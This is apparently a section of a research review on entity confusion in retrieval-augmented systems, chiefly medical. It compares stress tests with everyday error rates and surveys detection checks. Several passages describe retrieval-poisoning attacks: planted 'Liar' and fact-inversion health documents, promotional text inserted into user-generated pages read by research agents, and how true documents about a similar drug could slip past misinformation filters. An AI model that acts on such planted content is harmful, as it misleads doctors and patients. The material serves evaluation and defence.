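*Lazy Grounding* lists the kinds of edit used to rewrite the questions, including off-by-one shifts, narrower scopes and chains of relations, but gives no count for each kind, so readers can't tell how many rewrites changed the entity and how many changed a date, a place or another condition. The nine worked examples in the paper's appendix divide as follows.

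| What the rewrite changes | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The entity | 1 | A family of fungi instead of the order it belongs to |
| A date or period | 2 | Albums from 2001–2009 instead of 2000–2009 |
| The fact requested | 5 | The director of an episode instead of its number |
| The whole to a part | 1 | An empress's sons instead of all her children |

In the example that changes the entity, the question asks for a digit calculated from the database ID of *Helotiales*, an order of fungi. The right answer is 3. Gemini showed entity confusion by answering 6, the digit that the planted page gives for a family within that order. One of the five examples in the third row is a borderline case, because the rewrite asks for a person's brother instead of the person, and Tongyi answered with the brother's name.

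Entity changes were probably a minority, though nine examples chosen for illustration can't give a reliable share. The model that wrote the new questions had instructions to keep the entities the same as far as possible, and the planner used a "related entity" only when too few of the standard edits suited a question. The 5.9-point loss is therefore evidence that agents misapply true documents in general, but it isn't an estimate of how often they confuse entities.

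Some of the planted documents may also have been false. Three annotators checked 40 of the rewritten questions. The planted answer was wrong for the original question in all 40 cases, as intended, but the annotators could verify it as correct for the rewritten question in only 34. With a sample this small, the share of verifiable answers across all the rewritten questions could be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. Some of the agents that adopted a planted answer may therefore have simply repeated a false claim.

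### False documents in the health domain

A false document about the staff question would give 108 as the figure for 2024. Research on planted documents has mostly dealt with falsehoods like this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) measured their effect on answers to 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other health topics, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. For each question, assessors at the TREC retrieval conference had labelled real web documents as helpful if they agreed with the medical consensus, or harmful if they contradicted it.

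Amirshahi and colleagues added adversarial documents that language models wrote in six ways. Some reworded an existing harmful document. "Fact-inversion" documents reversed the claims in a helpful one, and "Liar" documents argued for the wrong answer from scratch. In the main experiment, the model received a single document, and a second model judged whether the first model's answer agreed with the consensus on whether the treatment works. These are the accuracies on the 27 general questions when the user asked neutrally.

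| Model | No document | Helpful | Harmful | Fact-inversion | Liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 34.5% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 37.1% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 31.0% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 38.0% | 1.3% |
| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 30.6% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 27.9% | 0.4% |

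GPT-5 answered four out of five questions correctly from memory, but one Liar document reversed nearly all of those answers. The models did better on COVID-19 questions, where GPT-5 still scored 31.1% with a Liar document and GPT-4.1 scored 19.2%. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models more heavily to resist misinformation about the pandemic. Models would presumably not have had such training for a new drug.

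The wording of the question also mattered. The models received a neutral version, one that presupposed the right answer, and one that presupposed the wrong answer. For a treatment that works, the misleading version had the user say that they had heard of it and didn't believe it. With no document, GPT-4.1 scored 92.5% when the user leaned the right way and 66.7% when the user leaned the wrong way. With a harmful document, it scored 50.9% and 32.6%. Amirshahi and colleagues report the same order across models, but their results include exceptions. With some reworded documents, Claude 3.5 Haiku did slightly better when the user leaned the wrong way.

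Adding a helpful document partly restored accuracy. On questions that leaned toward the correct answer, GPT-4.1 scored 1.7% with a Liar document alone, 39.1% with a helpful document before it, and 45.0% with a helpful document after it. When eight of ten passages were helpful, accuracy was often 100%.

In another experiment, a reranker chose the ten passages from everything available. About 94% of its choices on the general questions were adversarial, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 13.0%. These results were partly due to the collection, which held six adversarial documents for every helpful one. About 77% of the documents were adversarial before any ranking, a far higher share than a real medical collection would contain.

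### Comparing true and false documents

These health tests put the documents straight into the prompt, so they don't show whether an agent that can keep searching would recover. Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested this in *The Synthetic Web* by generating small artificial internets with thousands of articles and placing one false article at the top of an agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could search without limit and true articles were available. It made hardly any more tool calls, averaging 6.6 per question compared with 6.5 without the false article. Among people who tried a sample of the questions, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%.

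| Study | Planted documents | How they reached the model | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten, true of a neighbouring question | Competed for a place in the top ten | From −17.3 to +9.3 points |
| Shah and Ozgur | One, false | Fixed at the top of the first search | −46.9 points for GPT-5 |
| Amirshahi and colleagues | One, false | Was the only document | −79.0 points for GPT-5 with a Liar document |

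The false documents did far more damage, but they also had much better positions. Shah and Ozgur had also removed every question that a strong model could answer from memory. A fairer comparison would show the same agent the same page in the same place and change only the year, so that one version truthfully gives 108 for 2023 and the other falsely gives 108 for 2024. The false version would probably still do more harm, because the agent could see that the true one is about another year.

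True documents have a different advantage in that they contain nothing for a misinformation filter to detect. Such a filter compares a document's claims with a trusted source, such as published trials or the medical consensus. A good filter can catch a page that denies that an effective eczema drug works, because the page contradicts the trials. It won't always succeed, and the adversarial documents in the health study came from earlier work that had designed them to evade filters. The page about staff in 2023, however, contains no false claim, so even a perfect fact-checker would pass it. The error arises only when an agent uses the page to answer a question about 2024, and a filter that checks documents on their own doesn't take that question into account.

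The operator also cannot simply delete such pages, because the 2023 figure is the right answer for someone who asks about 2023, and doctors who ask about Y need the trials of Y to stay in a medical collection. Restricting the search to trusted sites would keep out some planted pages, true or false, but a trial of Y in a leading journal would still get through. *Position: Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* makes the related point that patients can get a wrong impression from answers that are literally accurate and drawn from real sources. To catch a misapplied document, a system has to compare it with the question, as an entity-attribution check does.

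### What an attacker would need

An attacker has to be able to put text where the system searches, and the system has to retrieve it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, point out that studies of planted documents usually assume one or both of these conditions. It is hard to add text to a curated collection, such as a hospital's own guidelines. Anyone can publish on the open web, but a search engine may not return the page.

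Sites that accept contributions from the public make both steps easier. In tests of three open research agents, such sites supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and the same few pages often came up for many questions on a topic. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov simulated adding a short promotional text to one of these pages. When the search returned the altered snippet, 38% to 51% of the agents' reports mentioned the promoted product or business. The text promoted entities such as a fictitious restaurant, so these rates may not apply to true statements about a neighbouring entity.

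An attacker who planted only true documents also couldn't choose just any wrong answer, as they could with false ones. They would need a real, similar entity whose figure happens to suit them. For example, the seller of a weak drug X would need a better drug Y for the same disease. For many diseases one exists, and its trials are already in the collection without anyone having planted them.

*Lazy Grounding* added its planted records to the results only after the search, so it is unknown whether they would rank highly in a live index. To reach the agent, the records had to outrank real results only on embedding similarity, and a model had written them around a close variant of the question. Search engines also rank pages by factors such as a site's reputation and the links to it.

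Other recent evaluations have the same gap. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) used a mock search service and published nothing on the open web. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) tests edited pages in recommendation lists but explicitly does not test whether an edit would survive a live search system. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026), the software scored each false document as if the user's question were part of its text, which gave the false documents an advantage over the real ones.

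At least one informal test has been done on the live web, using a false page. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he posted an article about technology journalists who excel at eating hot dogs on his personal website, which has few visitors. Less than a day later, according to Futurism, ChatGPT and two of Google's AI products repeated his claims, though Anthropic's Claude did not. Germain's page probably had almost no competition, since hardly anyone else had written on the subject. A planted page about a drug approved a few months ago might also face less competition than one about a well-known drug, which would compete with thousands of pages, at least in systems that search the open web.

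## What does a stress test say about everyday error rates?

A stress test measures what a model does with misleading documents that a tester has put in its prompt. A hospital deciding whether to use a RAG system needs to know what share of its doctors' questions will get a wrong answer, which also depends on how often an ordinary search returns misleading documents.

A simple sum connects the two numbers. Suppose every question falls under exactly one retrieval condition. Let wᵢ be the share of questions that fall under condition i, and let eᵢ be the error rate under that condition. The everyday rate is then

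E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

In the invented case below, one model answers questions about all drugs and then questions about new drugs only.

| Evidence on the queried drug | Error rate | Share of questions, all drugs | Adds to the everyday rate | Share of questions, new drugs | Adds to the everyday rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 1% | 85% | 0.85 points | 40% | 0.40 points |
| Mixed with evidence on other drugs | 10% | 12% | 1.20 points | 35% | 3.50 points |
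| Absent | 70% | 3% | 2.10 points | 25% | 17.50 points |
| Everyday rate | | | 4.15% | | 21.40% |

A stress test with no evidence on the queried drug would produce a 70% error rate for questions about both new drugs and other drugs, but the everyday error rate is five times as high for new drugs as for the others. Across all drugs, 3% of the questions produce half of the errors.

Two models can also rank differently in the sum than in the stress test. Suppose a second model has error rates of 3%, 12% and 40%. It does much better than the first model in the stress test and on new drugs, where its everyday error rate is 15.4%. Over all drugs, however, its rate is 5.19%, compared with the first model's 4.15%, because it makes slightly more errors when evidence is ample, which is the case for 85% of the questions.

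The sum uses the average error rate over all the questions under a condition, but testers tend to measure the hardest of them, so a stress-test rate should not go straight into the sum. In cell J of the drug design, the prompt contains four trials of Y with results and no trial of X. A real search that finds no trial of X might also return four trials of Y with results, or it might return reviews and laboratory studies with no response rate to copy. If half of the real cases resembled cell J and the other half had an error rate of 10%, the average for the "absent" row would be 40% instead of 70%. The everyday rate would then be 3.25% over all drugs and 13.9% for new ones.

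### The rate in a deployed system

Caruzzo and colleagues measured entity confusion in a deployed RAG system across 740 drug–disease pairs. They found it in 7.8% of cases overall and in 13.6% of those involving recently approved drugs.

If each pair contributed one answer, the 7.8% is about 58 confused answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 10%. Pairs that share a drug probably share some errors, which would widen the interval. With four pairs per drug and a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, it would run from about 6% to 11%. Any labelling mistakes would add to this uncertainty.

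The 13.6% error rate for recently approved drugs is less certain because it comes from a subset whose size the abstract doesn't give. With 100 pairs, the interval would be about 8% to 22%, and with 300 it would be about 10% to 18%. Recently approved drugs can make up at most about 57% of all pairs, because a larger share would imply more errors than the whole sample contains. If they made up 40%, the error rate for older drugs would be about 4%.

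The abstract also omits how the researchers chose the pairs, which affects what the 7.8% means because doctors ask about some pairs far more often than others. Suppose 10% of the pairs account for 80% of the questions, and their error rate is only 2% because they involve familiar drugs with many trials. The other pairs would need an error rate of about 8.4% for the average over pairs to be 7.8%, but only about 3.3% of doctors' questions would get a confused answer. That share could also be above 7.8% if doctors mostly look up drugs they don't know well.

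The higher rate for new drugs could come from the shares in the sum, because searches find fewer trials of these drugs, or from the error rates, because models contain less information about them. Sorting the 740 pairs by what the search returned and comparing old and new drugs within each group would separate the two explanations.

### Why 7.8% and 87% don't conflict

The 7.8% is much lower than the 87% in the same researchers' benchmark because it is an average over whatever one system's search happened to return. The 87% came from the worst of 13 models under the hardest conditions.

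Suppose the deployed system made errors only under the hardest conditions. If it used the worst model, which was confused 87% of the time under those conditions, they would have to occur for about 9% of the pairs, because 9% of 87% is 7.8%. If it used the best model, which was confused 8% of the time, they could occur for almost every pair. The abstract doesn't identify the system's model, so the benchmark range puts almost no limit on how common the hardest conditions are.

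Working backwards from an everyday error rate of 7.8% is no easier. Even if the error rate outside the hard conditions is assumed to be 1%, very different combinations of how common those conditions are and how high the error rate is under them give the same everyday rate.

| Share of pairs under hard conditions | Error rate under those conditions | Everyday rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 7.8% |
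| 20% | 35% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 14.6% | 7.8% |

In the top row, a few bad retrievals cause nearly all the wrong answers, so a hospital in that situation should try to fix its search. In the bottom row, the search fails half the time, but the model usually answers correctly anyway. To find out which row applies, someone has to check the retrieved documents as well as the answers.

### How often does a medical search find the right evidence?

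Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts judge the relevance of passages retrieved for 100 real patient questions and 100 case questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, a biomedical search tool returned 16 passages from sources such as PubMed, clinical guidelines and textbooks. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of the statements that a correct answer had to contain.

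They judged 22% of the passages relevant, or three to four out of 16. The share was 15% for the exam-style questions, which implies about 28% for the patients' questions. Together, the 16 passages covered only 33% of the statements the answers needed.

The other 78% were not all about the wrong entity. A passage about the right drug would count as irrelevant if it gave the drug's history when the question was about its dose. The 22% is also a share of passages, but the weighted sum is calculated from shares of questions. Every question might have three or four relevant passages, or about a fifth of the questions might have 16 each and the rest none. A model would be far more likely to confuse entities in the second case.

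Still, the result makes it hard to believe that a medical search almost always returns ample evidence, as in the 85% row of the invented case. The models also weren't good at picking out the relevant evidence they had. Of the passages GPT-4o used as references, 41% were relevant, and it used 49% of the relevant passages available. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 43% and 28%. The factuality of GPT-4o's responses fell by up to 6% with retrieval. The experts agreed well about relevance but only moderately about factuality.

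Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may select evidence better. But a newer model would get the same search results unless it rewrote the query or searched again.

### The weighted sum with real numbers

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial RAG systems on 1,000 short factual questions, three times each. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the systems. They gave every system the same web documents, one for each question. Afterwards they found that 18 of the documents didn't contain the answer. They kept these accidental gaps as a test, because a system that answers only from its documents should decline those questions.

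Out of 54 attempts (18 questions, three times each), CustomGPT.ai's system answered 9, or 16.7%. OpenAI's answered 12, or 22.2%, and Google's Gemini system answered 53, or 98.1%. One sentence in the paper gives the range as 0–98%, but the lowest measured rate was 16.7%. On the questions the collection did cover, each system got about 2% wrong.

The 98.1% includes correct answers, so it is not an error rate in the usual sense. Gemini answered 33 of its 53 gap questions correctly, presumably from memory, but Do Rosario and colleagues counted these as violations because the documents didn't support them. Counting only wrong answers lets us fill in the weighted sum. The table's last column is a projection that raises the share of gap questions from 1.8% to 20% and keeps the error rates the same. OpenAI's entries are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

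| System | Wrong when the collection covers the question | Wrong when it doesn't | Wrong overall, with 1.8% gaps | Wrong overall, with 20% gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 2.2% | 5.6% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI | 1.7% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemini | 2.4% | 37.0% | 3.0% | 9.3% |

The three systems make similar numbers of errors when there are few gaps, but Gemini makes about three times as many as CustomGPT.ai's system when there are more gaps, even though none of the systems has changed.

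The projected error rate would be higher for a new drug, because the model has no memory of it to draw on. If every answer Gemini gave to a gap question were wrong, its overall error rate would be about 21.5% when 20% of questions are gap questions. Similarly, Do Rosario and colleagues expect that a system that rarely declines to answer will fabricate answers about private documents, but they haven't tested this.

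These figures are rough because there were only 18 gap questions. CustomGPT.ai's system and OpenAI's differ by one question, three against four, which is too few to separate them. Gemini's much higher rate is less likely to be chance, but the comparison used one of Google's faster models, with its reasoning set to the minimum. The instructions gave no obvious advantage to CustomGPT.ai, the researchers' employer. The researchers told the OpenAI and Gemini systems to decline when the documents lacked an answer, and later found that this instruction had never reached CustomGPT.ai's system. They also published their logs, and OpenAI's system came first on their main score.

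The study didn't count entity confusion. Nearly all the wrong answers from CustomGPT.ai and Gemini on covered questions came with retrieved sources, and Do Rosario and colleagues think the search had usually returned text that wasn't enough to answer the question. Some of that text may have been about a neighbouring entity, but finding out would require sorting the wrong answers by entity.

### An average can hide the worst case

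A collection with some bad documents in it may seem like a reasonable compromise between an ordinary test and a stress test. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, show what such a test can miss. They started from multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects and had a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, write a short reference article for each. The same model then wrote 12 damaged versions of every article, using four kinds of damage at three levels of severity:

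- factual corruption, which replaces the right answer with a plausible wrong one
- contradiction, which asserts a wrong answer
- numeric typos, which change figures but keep the right answer
- relevance poisoning, which replaces content with filler on a related topic

All 182,546 documents went into one collection, and the software controlled which of them a search could find. Five models answered 700 questions under 15 conditions: no documents, clean documents only, each of the 12 kinds of damaged document, and everything mixed together. The table gives their accuracy, with the lowest score among the 12 damaged-document conditions in the last column.

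| Model | No documents | Clean only | Mixed | Worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 95.0% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 91.3% | 49.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 82.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 81.6% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 74.7% | 23.1% |

In the mixed condition, about 79% of the retrieved passages were damaged, yet every model did far better than in its worst condition. Clean passages were often available alongside the damaged ones, and two of the four kinds of damage did little harm. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B appear about equally robust in the mixed condition, but their worst scores are 12 points apart.

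Yang and colleagues' results give little support to their claim that treating mixed accuracy as worst-case accuracy reverses the ranking of the systems, because the five models rank in the same order on both measures. Claude Sonnet 4 does overtake DeepSeek R1 when results are averaged over the three levels of factual corruption, but only by about 2 points.

Moderate contradictions lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score to 41.1%, while subtle and obvious ones left it at about 56%. The model that wrote the documents also assigned the severity labels, and no human checked them, so the pattern may partly reflect how that model wrote. Even so, a tester who tried only obvious contradictions would have overestimated Sonnet 4's worst-case score by about 15 points.

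None of this tests entity confusion. The harmful documents in *RAGSTRESS* contain false statements, whereas the trials of Y in the doctor's case are true. Relevance poisoning is meant to produce related text that lacks the answer, as a trial of Y does. It lowered most models' scores only slightly, and Yang and colleagues suggest that off-topic content is easy to discard. But Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.3% without documents and over 96% with the subtly and moderately poisoned ones, so those documents must still have given it most of the answers. These results therefore can't show what models do when the right evidence is missing.

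Yang and colleagues offer the benchmark as a way to compare systems under identical conditions and don't claim that it predicts failure rates in any real collection. The result for the mixed condition is an average weighted by the experiment's design, which used 12 damaged documents for every clean one.

Error rates on ordinary questions also vary between systems. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) compared several combinations of search method and model on two sets of legal questions. On questions about European data protection law, the share of answers with a hallucination ranged from 20.1% for GPT-5 with keyword search to 48.3% for Llama3-8B with an embedding-based search. On the other set, it ranged from 8.33% to 45.8%. Most of the hallucinated claims lacked support in the retrieved text, so these figures mainly concern confabulation. Still, they suggest that the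 7.8% from one deployed medical system may be a poor predictor of another system's rate.

### Errors outside the laboratory

A few errors by widely used products have led to court cases or published warnings, and some of them involve entity confusion.

Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes the clearest case, from the regional court in Aachen. A doctor had been a professor and head physician at a German university hospital until June 2026. When someone searched for his name together with the German word for being released from one's duties, Google's AI Mode replied that he had been suspended and convicted of a crime, and had fought several cases in the labour courts. These events concerned another former professor. Google declined to act on the doctor's complaint, and the court then prohibited the answers in a preliminary injunction. Similar answers had appeared when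 he added other search terms, so the mix-up affected a whole group of questions about him, but it would barely change an average error rate over all Google searches.

A Munich case seems to combine entity confusion with confabulation. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court found that Google's AI summaries had mixed up two publishers with other companies that really were dubious, and had drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The judgment itself, LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026), lists the claims that the court prohibited, including that a publisher lured customers into subscription traps and that it often changed its name and web address to make itself harder to identify. According to PPC Land's English translation of the judgment (2026), other searches during the dispute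 produced summaries that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a "dubious" company.

In a Hamburg case, by contrast, there is no sign that a second company was involved. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports that an AI summary claimed customers had sharply criticised a business. Google could not produce solid sources for this criticism in court. The error looks like plain confabulation, although the legal complaint was much the same.

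The medical example is harder to classify. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined OpenEvidence, a medical search tool whose maker claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it. The tool made mistakes in dosing recommendations for a heart medication, according to the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that didn't apply. That research might have concerned a different drug, which would make the error a possible case of entity confusion, but it might equally have concerned different patients or a different stage of pregnancy. The dosing mistakes could also have many causes.

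These cases show that entity confusion happens in widely used products, but not how often, because nobody knows how many answers were correct or how many errors went unnoticed. The German cases became known because a person or company found damaging and plainly false claims about themselves. A doctor who is given drug Y's response rate as drug X's has no similar reason to suspect an error, since the number is plausible and the citation is real. Court cases could therefore misrepresent which kinds of entity confusion are common.

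Accuracy surveys report errors as a share of the answers checked, but they usually pool every kind of error. Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* mentions a study, reported by The New York Times, that found about 9% of Google's AI summaries were wrong. The closeness of this figure to the 7.8% for drug–disease pairs means little, because the 9% covers all mistakes on general searches, while the 7.8% covers one kind of mistake on medical questions.

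### Choosing a measure

A stress test finds faults with far fewer questions than sampling ordinary use does. In the invented case, the model fails 70% of the time when evidence on the queried drug is absent. A tester who creates that condition has a better than 95% chance of seeing the failure within three questions. A tester who samples ordinary questions about all drugs meets the condition only 3% of the time and needs about 140 questions for a 95% chance. A stress test can also cover a situation that hasn't happened yet, such as the arrival of a new drug whose trials aren't in the collection.

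To compare models, a tester should give them all the same documents and report the result for each condition separately. An easy test may not separate the models at all. With clean documents, the five models in *RAGSTRESS* were within 1.4 points of one another. A single hard condition separates them, but a buyer whose doctors rarely meet that condition might be better off with the model that came second. Separate results let buyers weight each condition by how often their own doctors meet it.

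Estimating harm in use requires a sample of the questions people ask, with each question counted as often as it comes up. But in the invented case, a purely random sample of 300 questions would include only about nine from the "absent" row, which is too few to estimate its error rate. Taking 100 questions from each row and weighting the results by each row's true share of questions gives a much better estimate for that row. It also reduces the standard error of the everyday rate from about 1.2 to 0.9 percentage points. This method requires knowing the shares, which can be learned from the search logs without grading any answers.

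An estimate of harm should also multiply each term of the sum by how serious the error would be, since a wrong dose can do more damage than a wrong approval date. Refusals have a downside too, because a doctor who gets no answer has to look elsewhere. Do Rosario and colleagues weigh the two by giving one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining, and minus four for a wrong answer. They also count any answer to a gap question as wrong. A system with a probability p of being right can then expect p − 4(1 − p) points if it answers, so answering beats declining only when p is above 80%. The ranking depends on the penalty, so someone has to decide how bad a wrong answer is before asking which system is best. Gemini came second of the three systems when a wrong answer lost one point and last when it lost nine.

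An operator can repeat a fixed set of test questions whenever the supplier updates the model or the search. A fixed set won't show that doctors have started asking about newer drugs, so the operator also has to track the share of questions in each row. Suppose the "absent" row grows from 3% to 6% of questions and the "ample" row shrinks by the same amount. The everyday error rate would rise from 4.15% to 6.22%. Detecting this rise from the answers, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of success, would take about 1,800 graded answers before the change and as many after it. Detecting the shift from the retrieved documents would take about 750 questions each time, without any grading.

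## How can entity confusion be detected and reduced?

Suppose the doctor's system is about to tell her that 62% of patients with D respond to X, citing a trial of Y. Three kinds of automatic check might examine the answer first.

| Check | What it tests | How the answer can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination check | Whether the answer invents or contradicts anything | The 62% is in the documents, and none of them gives a different figure for X |
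| Faithfulness check | Whether each claim follows from the retrieved text | The program tests "62% of patients responded" without the drug's name |
| Citation check | Whether the cited document is real and supports the sentence | The trial is real and reports 62% |

Caruzzo and colleagues report that answers with entity confusion can show no hallucinations, near-perfect faithfulness and real citations, and call the error "invisible" to all three checks. "Invisible" is too strong for a strict entailment test, which checks whether a claim must be true if the passage is true. A passage reporting that 62% of patients responded to drug Y doesn't entail that 62% respond to drug X. A test that keeps the drug's name in the claim should therefore reject the answer, provided the model running the test distinguishes the two names.

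### Why working checks can miss the error

The text being tested may already omit the drug's name. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, distinguish the statement that carries a citation from the full claim behind it. In their example, an answer attaches a citation to the word "tallest", but the full claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. They note that citations currently link documents to statements, but ideally would link documents to claims. In the doctor's case, the statement might be "the response rate was 62%", which the trial of Y fully supports.

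The same paper deals with a different fault, in which a model already has its answer and then finds a document to fit it. This happened with up to 57% of the citations in one of its experiments. With the doctor's citation, by contrast, the model did take the 62% from the cited trial, but the trial doesn't support the claim about X.

*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) checks biomedical RAG answers against the retrieved passages. A language model splits the answer into triples of subject, relation and object, and is told to keep entity names as they appear in the answer. The doctor's answer might become (X, has a response rate in D of, 62%). A model then compares each triple with the passages and labels it "entail", "contradict" or "neutral". Its instructions forbid outside knowledge and list evidence that is "not about the claim" as a reason for "neutral". If the passages are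 four trials of Y and a paper on how X acts, the label should therefore be "neutral".

However, a neutral verdict affects only some of the scores that MedRAGChecker reports. It lowers the faithfulness score, which is the share of claims that the passages entail, but it doesn't raise the hallucination rate or the safety-critical error rate, which count only contradictions. If the doctor's answer consisted of this one claim, it would score 0% for faithfulness, but both error rates would also be 0%, so an operator who watched only those rates would see nothing wrong. If the answer also contained nine sound claims about the disease, even its faithfulness score would be 90%.

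Extraction can also lose the name, because the prompt that extracts the triples contains the answer but not the question, and it forbids adding facts that the answer doesn't state. If the answer reads "The response rate was 62%", the triple may not name a drug. Ji and colleagues also trained smaller extraction models that receive the question, which should make this less likely.

A checking model can misread the evidence too. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, the claim is that doctors recommend aspirin for fever in children with viral infections. The retrieved snippet says that aspirin reduces fever, but it also mentions children, viral infections and Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness, and advises avoiding aspirin. The checker still gave a 0.93 probability that the snippet entailed the claim. A checker that can miss such a warning could also miss the name of the drug in a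 trial.

To correct such errors, Ji and colleagues combine the text score with a score from DRKG, a graph of known links between drugs, diseases and genes. If p is the probability of entailment from the text and s is the graph's score, their formula for the combined score P* amounts to

P* / (1 − P*) = (p / (1 − p))^β × (s / (1 − s))^(1 − β)

where β sets the weight of the text. In the aspirin example, the graph links the drug to Reye's syndrome, and the combined score fell to 0.20. In a human study of claims whose verdict the graph had changed, it raised agreement with the annotators from 63.4% to 69.8%.

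The graph could make entity confusion worse. Suppose the claim is that X works in D, and the text score is only 0.3 because every trial is of Y. If the graph links X to D with a score of 0.9 and β is 0.5, the combined score is 0.66. The claim then looks supported, although the documents contain no trial of X. If X isn't in the graph, the system uses the text score alone. DRKG dates from 2020, so it may well lack a drug approved a few months ago.

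### Does any existing framework catch it?

Caruzzo and colleagues claim that "no existing framework" checks whether the cited evidence concerns the queried entity. That is true of *RAG-X*, a framework built for medical question answering (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026). RAG-X judges retrieval by comparing each retrieved passage with a reference answer, but it doesn't compare the entities. A passage counts as containing the answer if it includes the exact text, shares at least 80% of the tokens, or has an embedding similarity of at least 0.75 with the answer.

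These rules could accept a passage about Y as containing the answer to a question about X. Suppose the reference answer is "In the main trial, 48% of patients with D responded to X", and a passage contains "In the main trial, 62% of patients with D responded to Y". Ten of the twelve words match, or 83%, so the passage would count as containing the answer. If the model then reported the 62%, RAG-X would probably classify the case as "effective use", its category for success.

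RAG-X can show where to look for errors by comparing whether the search found the answer with whether a second model judged the response to follow its context. On 59 questions about clinical guidelines, its best system was right 71% of the time and scored 0.84 for following the context, but the search found the answer for only 57.6% of the questions. For 20 questions (33.9%), the response appeared to follow passages that didn't contain the answer.

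Sivakumar and colleagues describe these "lucky guesses" as correct answers without support, but the scores that define the category don't measure correctness. The 20 lucky guesses and 29 effective uses total 49, but only about 42 of all 59 answers were correct, so at least seven of the 49 were wrong. A wrong answer that closely follows passages without the right answer could well be entity confusion, but someone would have to read these cases to find out. RAG-X also needs a reference answer, so it works on test questions but not on a doctor's new question.

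MedRAGChecker is a partial exception to the claim. Its entailment test should catch the doctor's case, but it would label the error neutral, like every other claim the passages don't settle, so an operator couldn't tell how many neutral verdicts came from the wrong drug. Ji and colleagues didn't test it on answers with swapped drugs. Running it on answers from cell J of the drug design would show how many of these errors it catches.

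Caruzzo and colleagues therefore seem right that these two frameworks lacked a separate comparison of entities, but wrong if they mean that no existing framework could detect the error. Two examples can't settle a claim about every framework. Zhao, Miao and colleagues reviewed evaluation methods for RAG in health care and found that the methods vary enough to make studies hard to compare. This variation also makes such a claim hard to verify.

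### How an entity-attribution check works

Caruzzo and colleagues define the check as "checking that cited evidence applies to the queried entity". Their abstract doesn't describe the program, but a check of this kind needs roughly four steps:

1. Extract the claim and its entity. If the answer reads "It produced a response in 62% of patients", the program needs the question to work out that "it" is X.
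2. Find the 62% in the cited passage and identify which drug those patients took. The passage may only mention "the study drug", in which case the program has to consult the title or the rest of the paper.
3. Convert both names to a common identifier, so that a brand name, a generic name and a company's development code for the same drug all match.
4. Compare the two identifiers, and flag the claim if they differ.

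Step 2 has to confirm that the cited passage contains the figure. Otherwise a model could take the 62% from a trial of Y and cite the paper on how X acts. The cited paper is about X, so a program that compared only the drugs would pass the answer.

The comparison in step 4 needs more than two outcomes:

| Claim in the answer | Cited evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 62% responded to X | Patients took X, under its brand name | Pass |
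| 62% responded to X | Patients took Y | Flag |
| 62% responded to Y, and no trial of X was found | Patients took Y | Pass |
| 62% responded to X | Patients took X and Y together | Flag, unless the answer mentions Y |
| 62% responded to X | The drug is unclear even from the full paper | Send to a person |

A program that only checked for documents about Y would reject the correct and useful answer in the third row. The program needs to check that the evidence for each claim is about the drug named in that claim, and that the answer doesn't present Y's result as an answer about X.

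Even when the drugs match, the answer can be wrong. The cited trial could have studied X in children, at another dose or in another disease, and a false document about X would also pass an entity-attribution check. This check therefore has to run alongside the others.

### How accurate is the check?

Caruzzo and colleagues report that 97.0% of the answers the check flags contain the error (precision), and that the check flags 98.7% of the answers that contain the error (recall). They measured both against human labels, which they adjusted with inverse-probability weighting.

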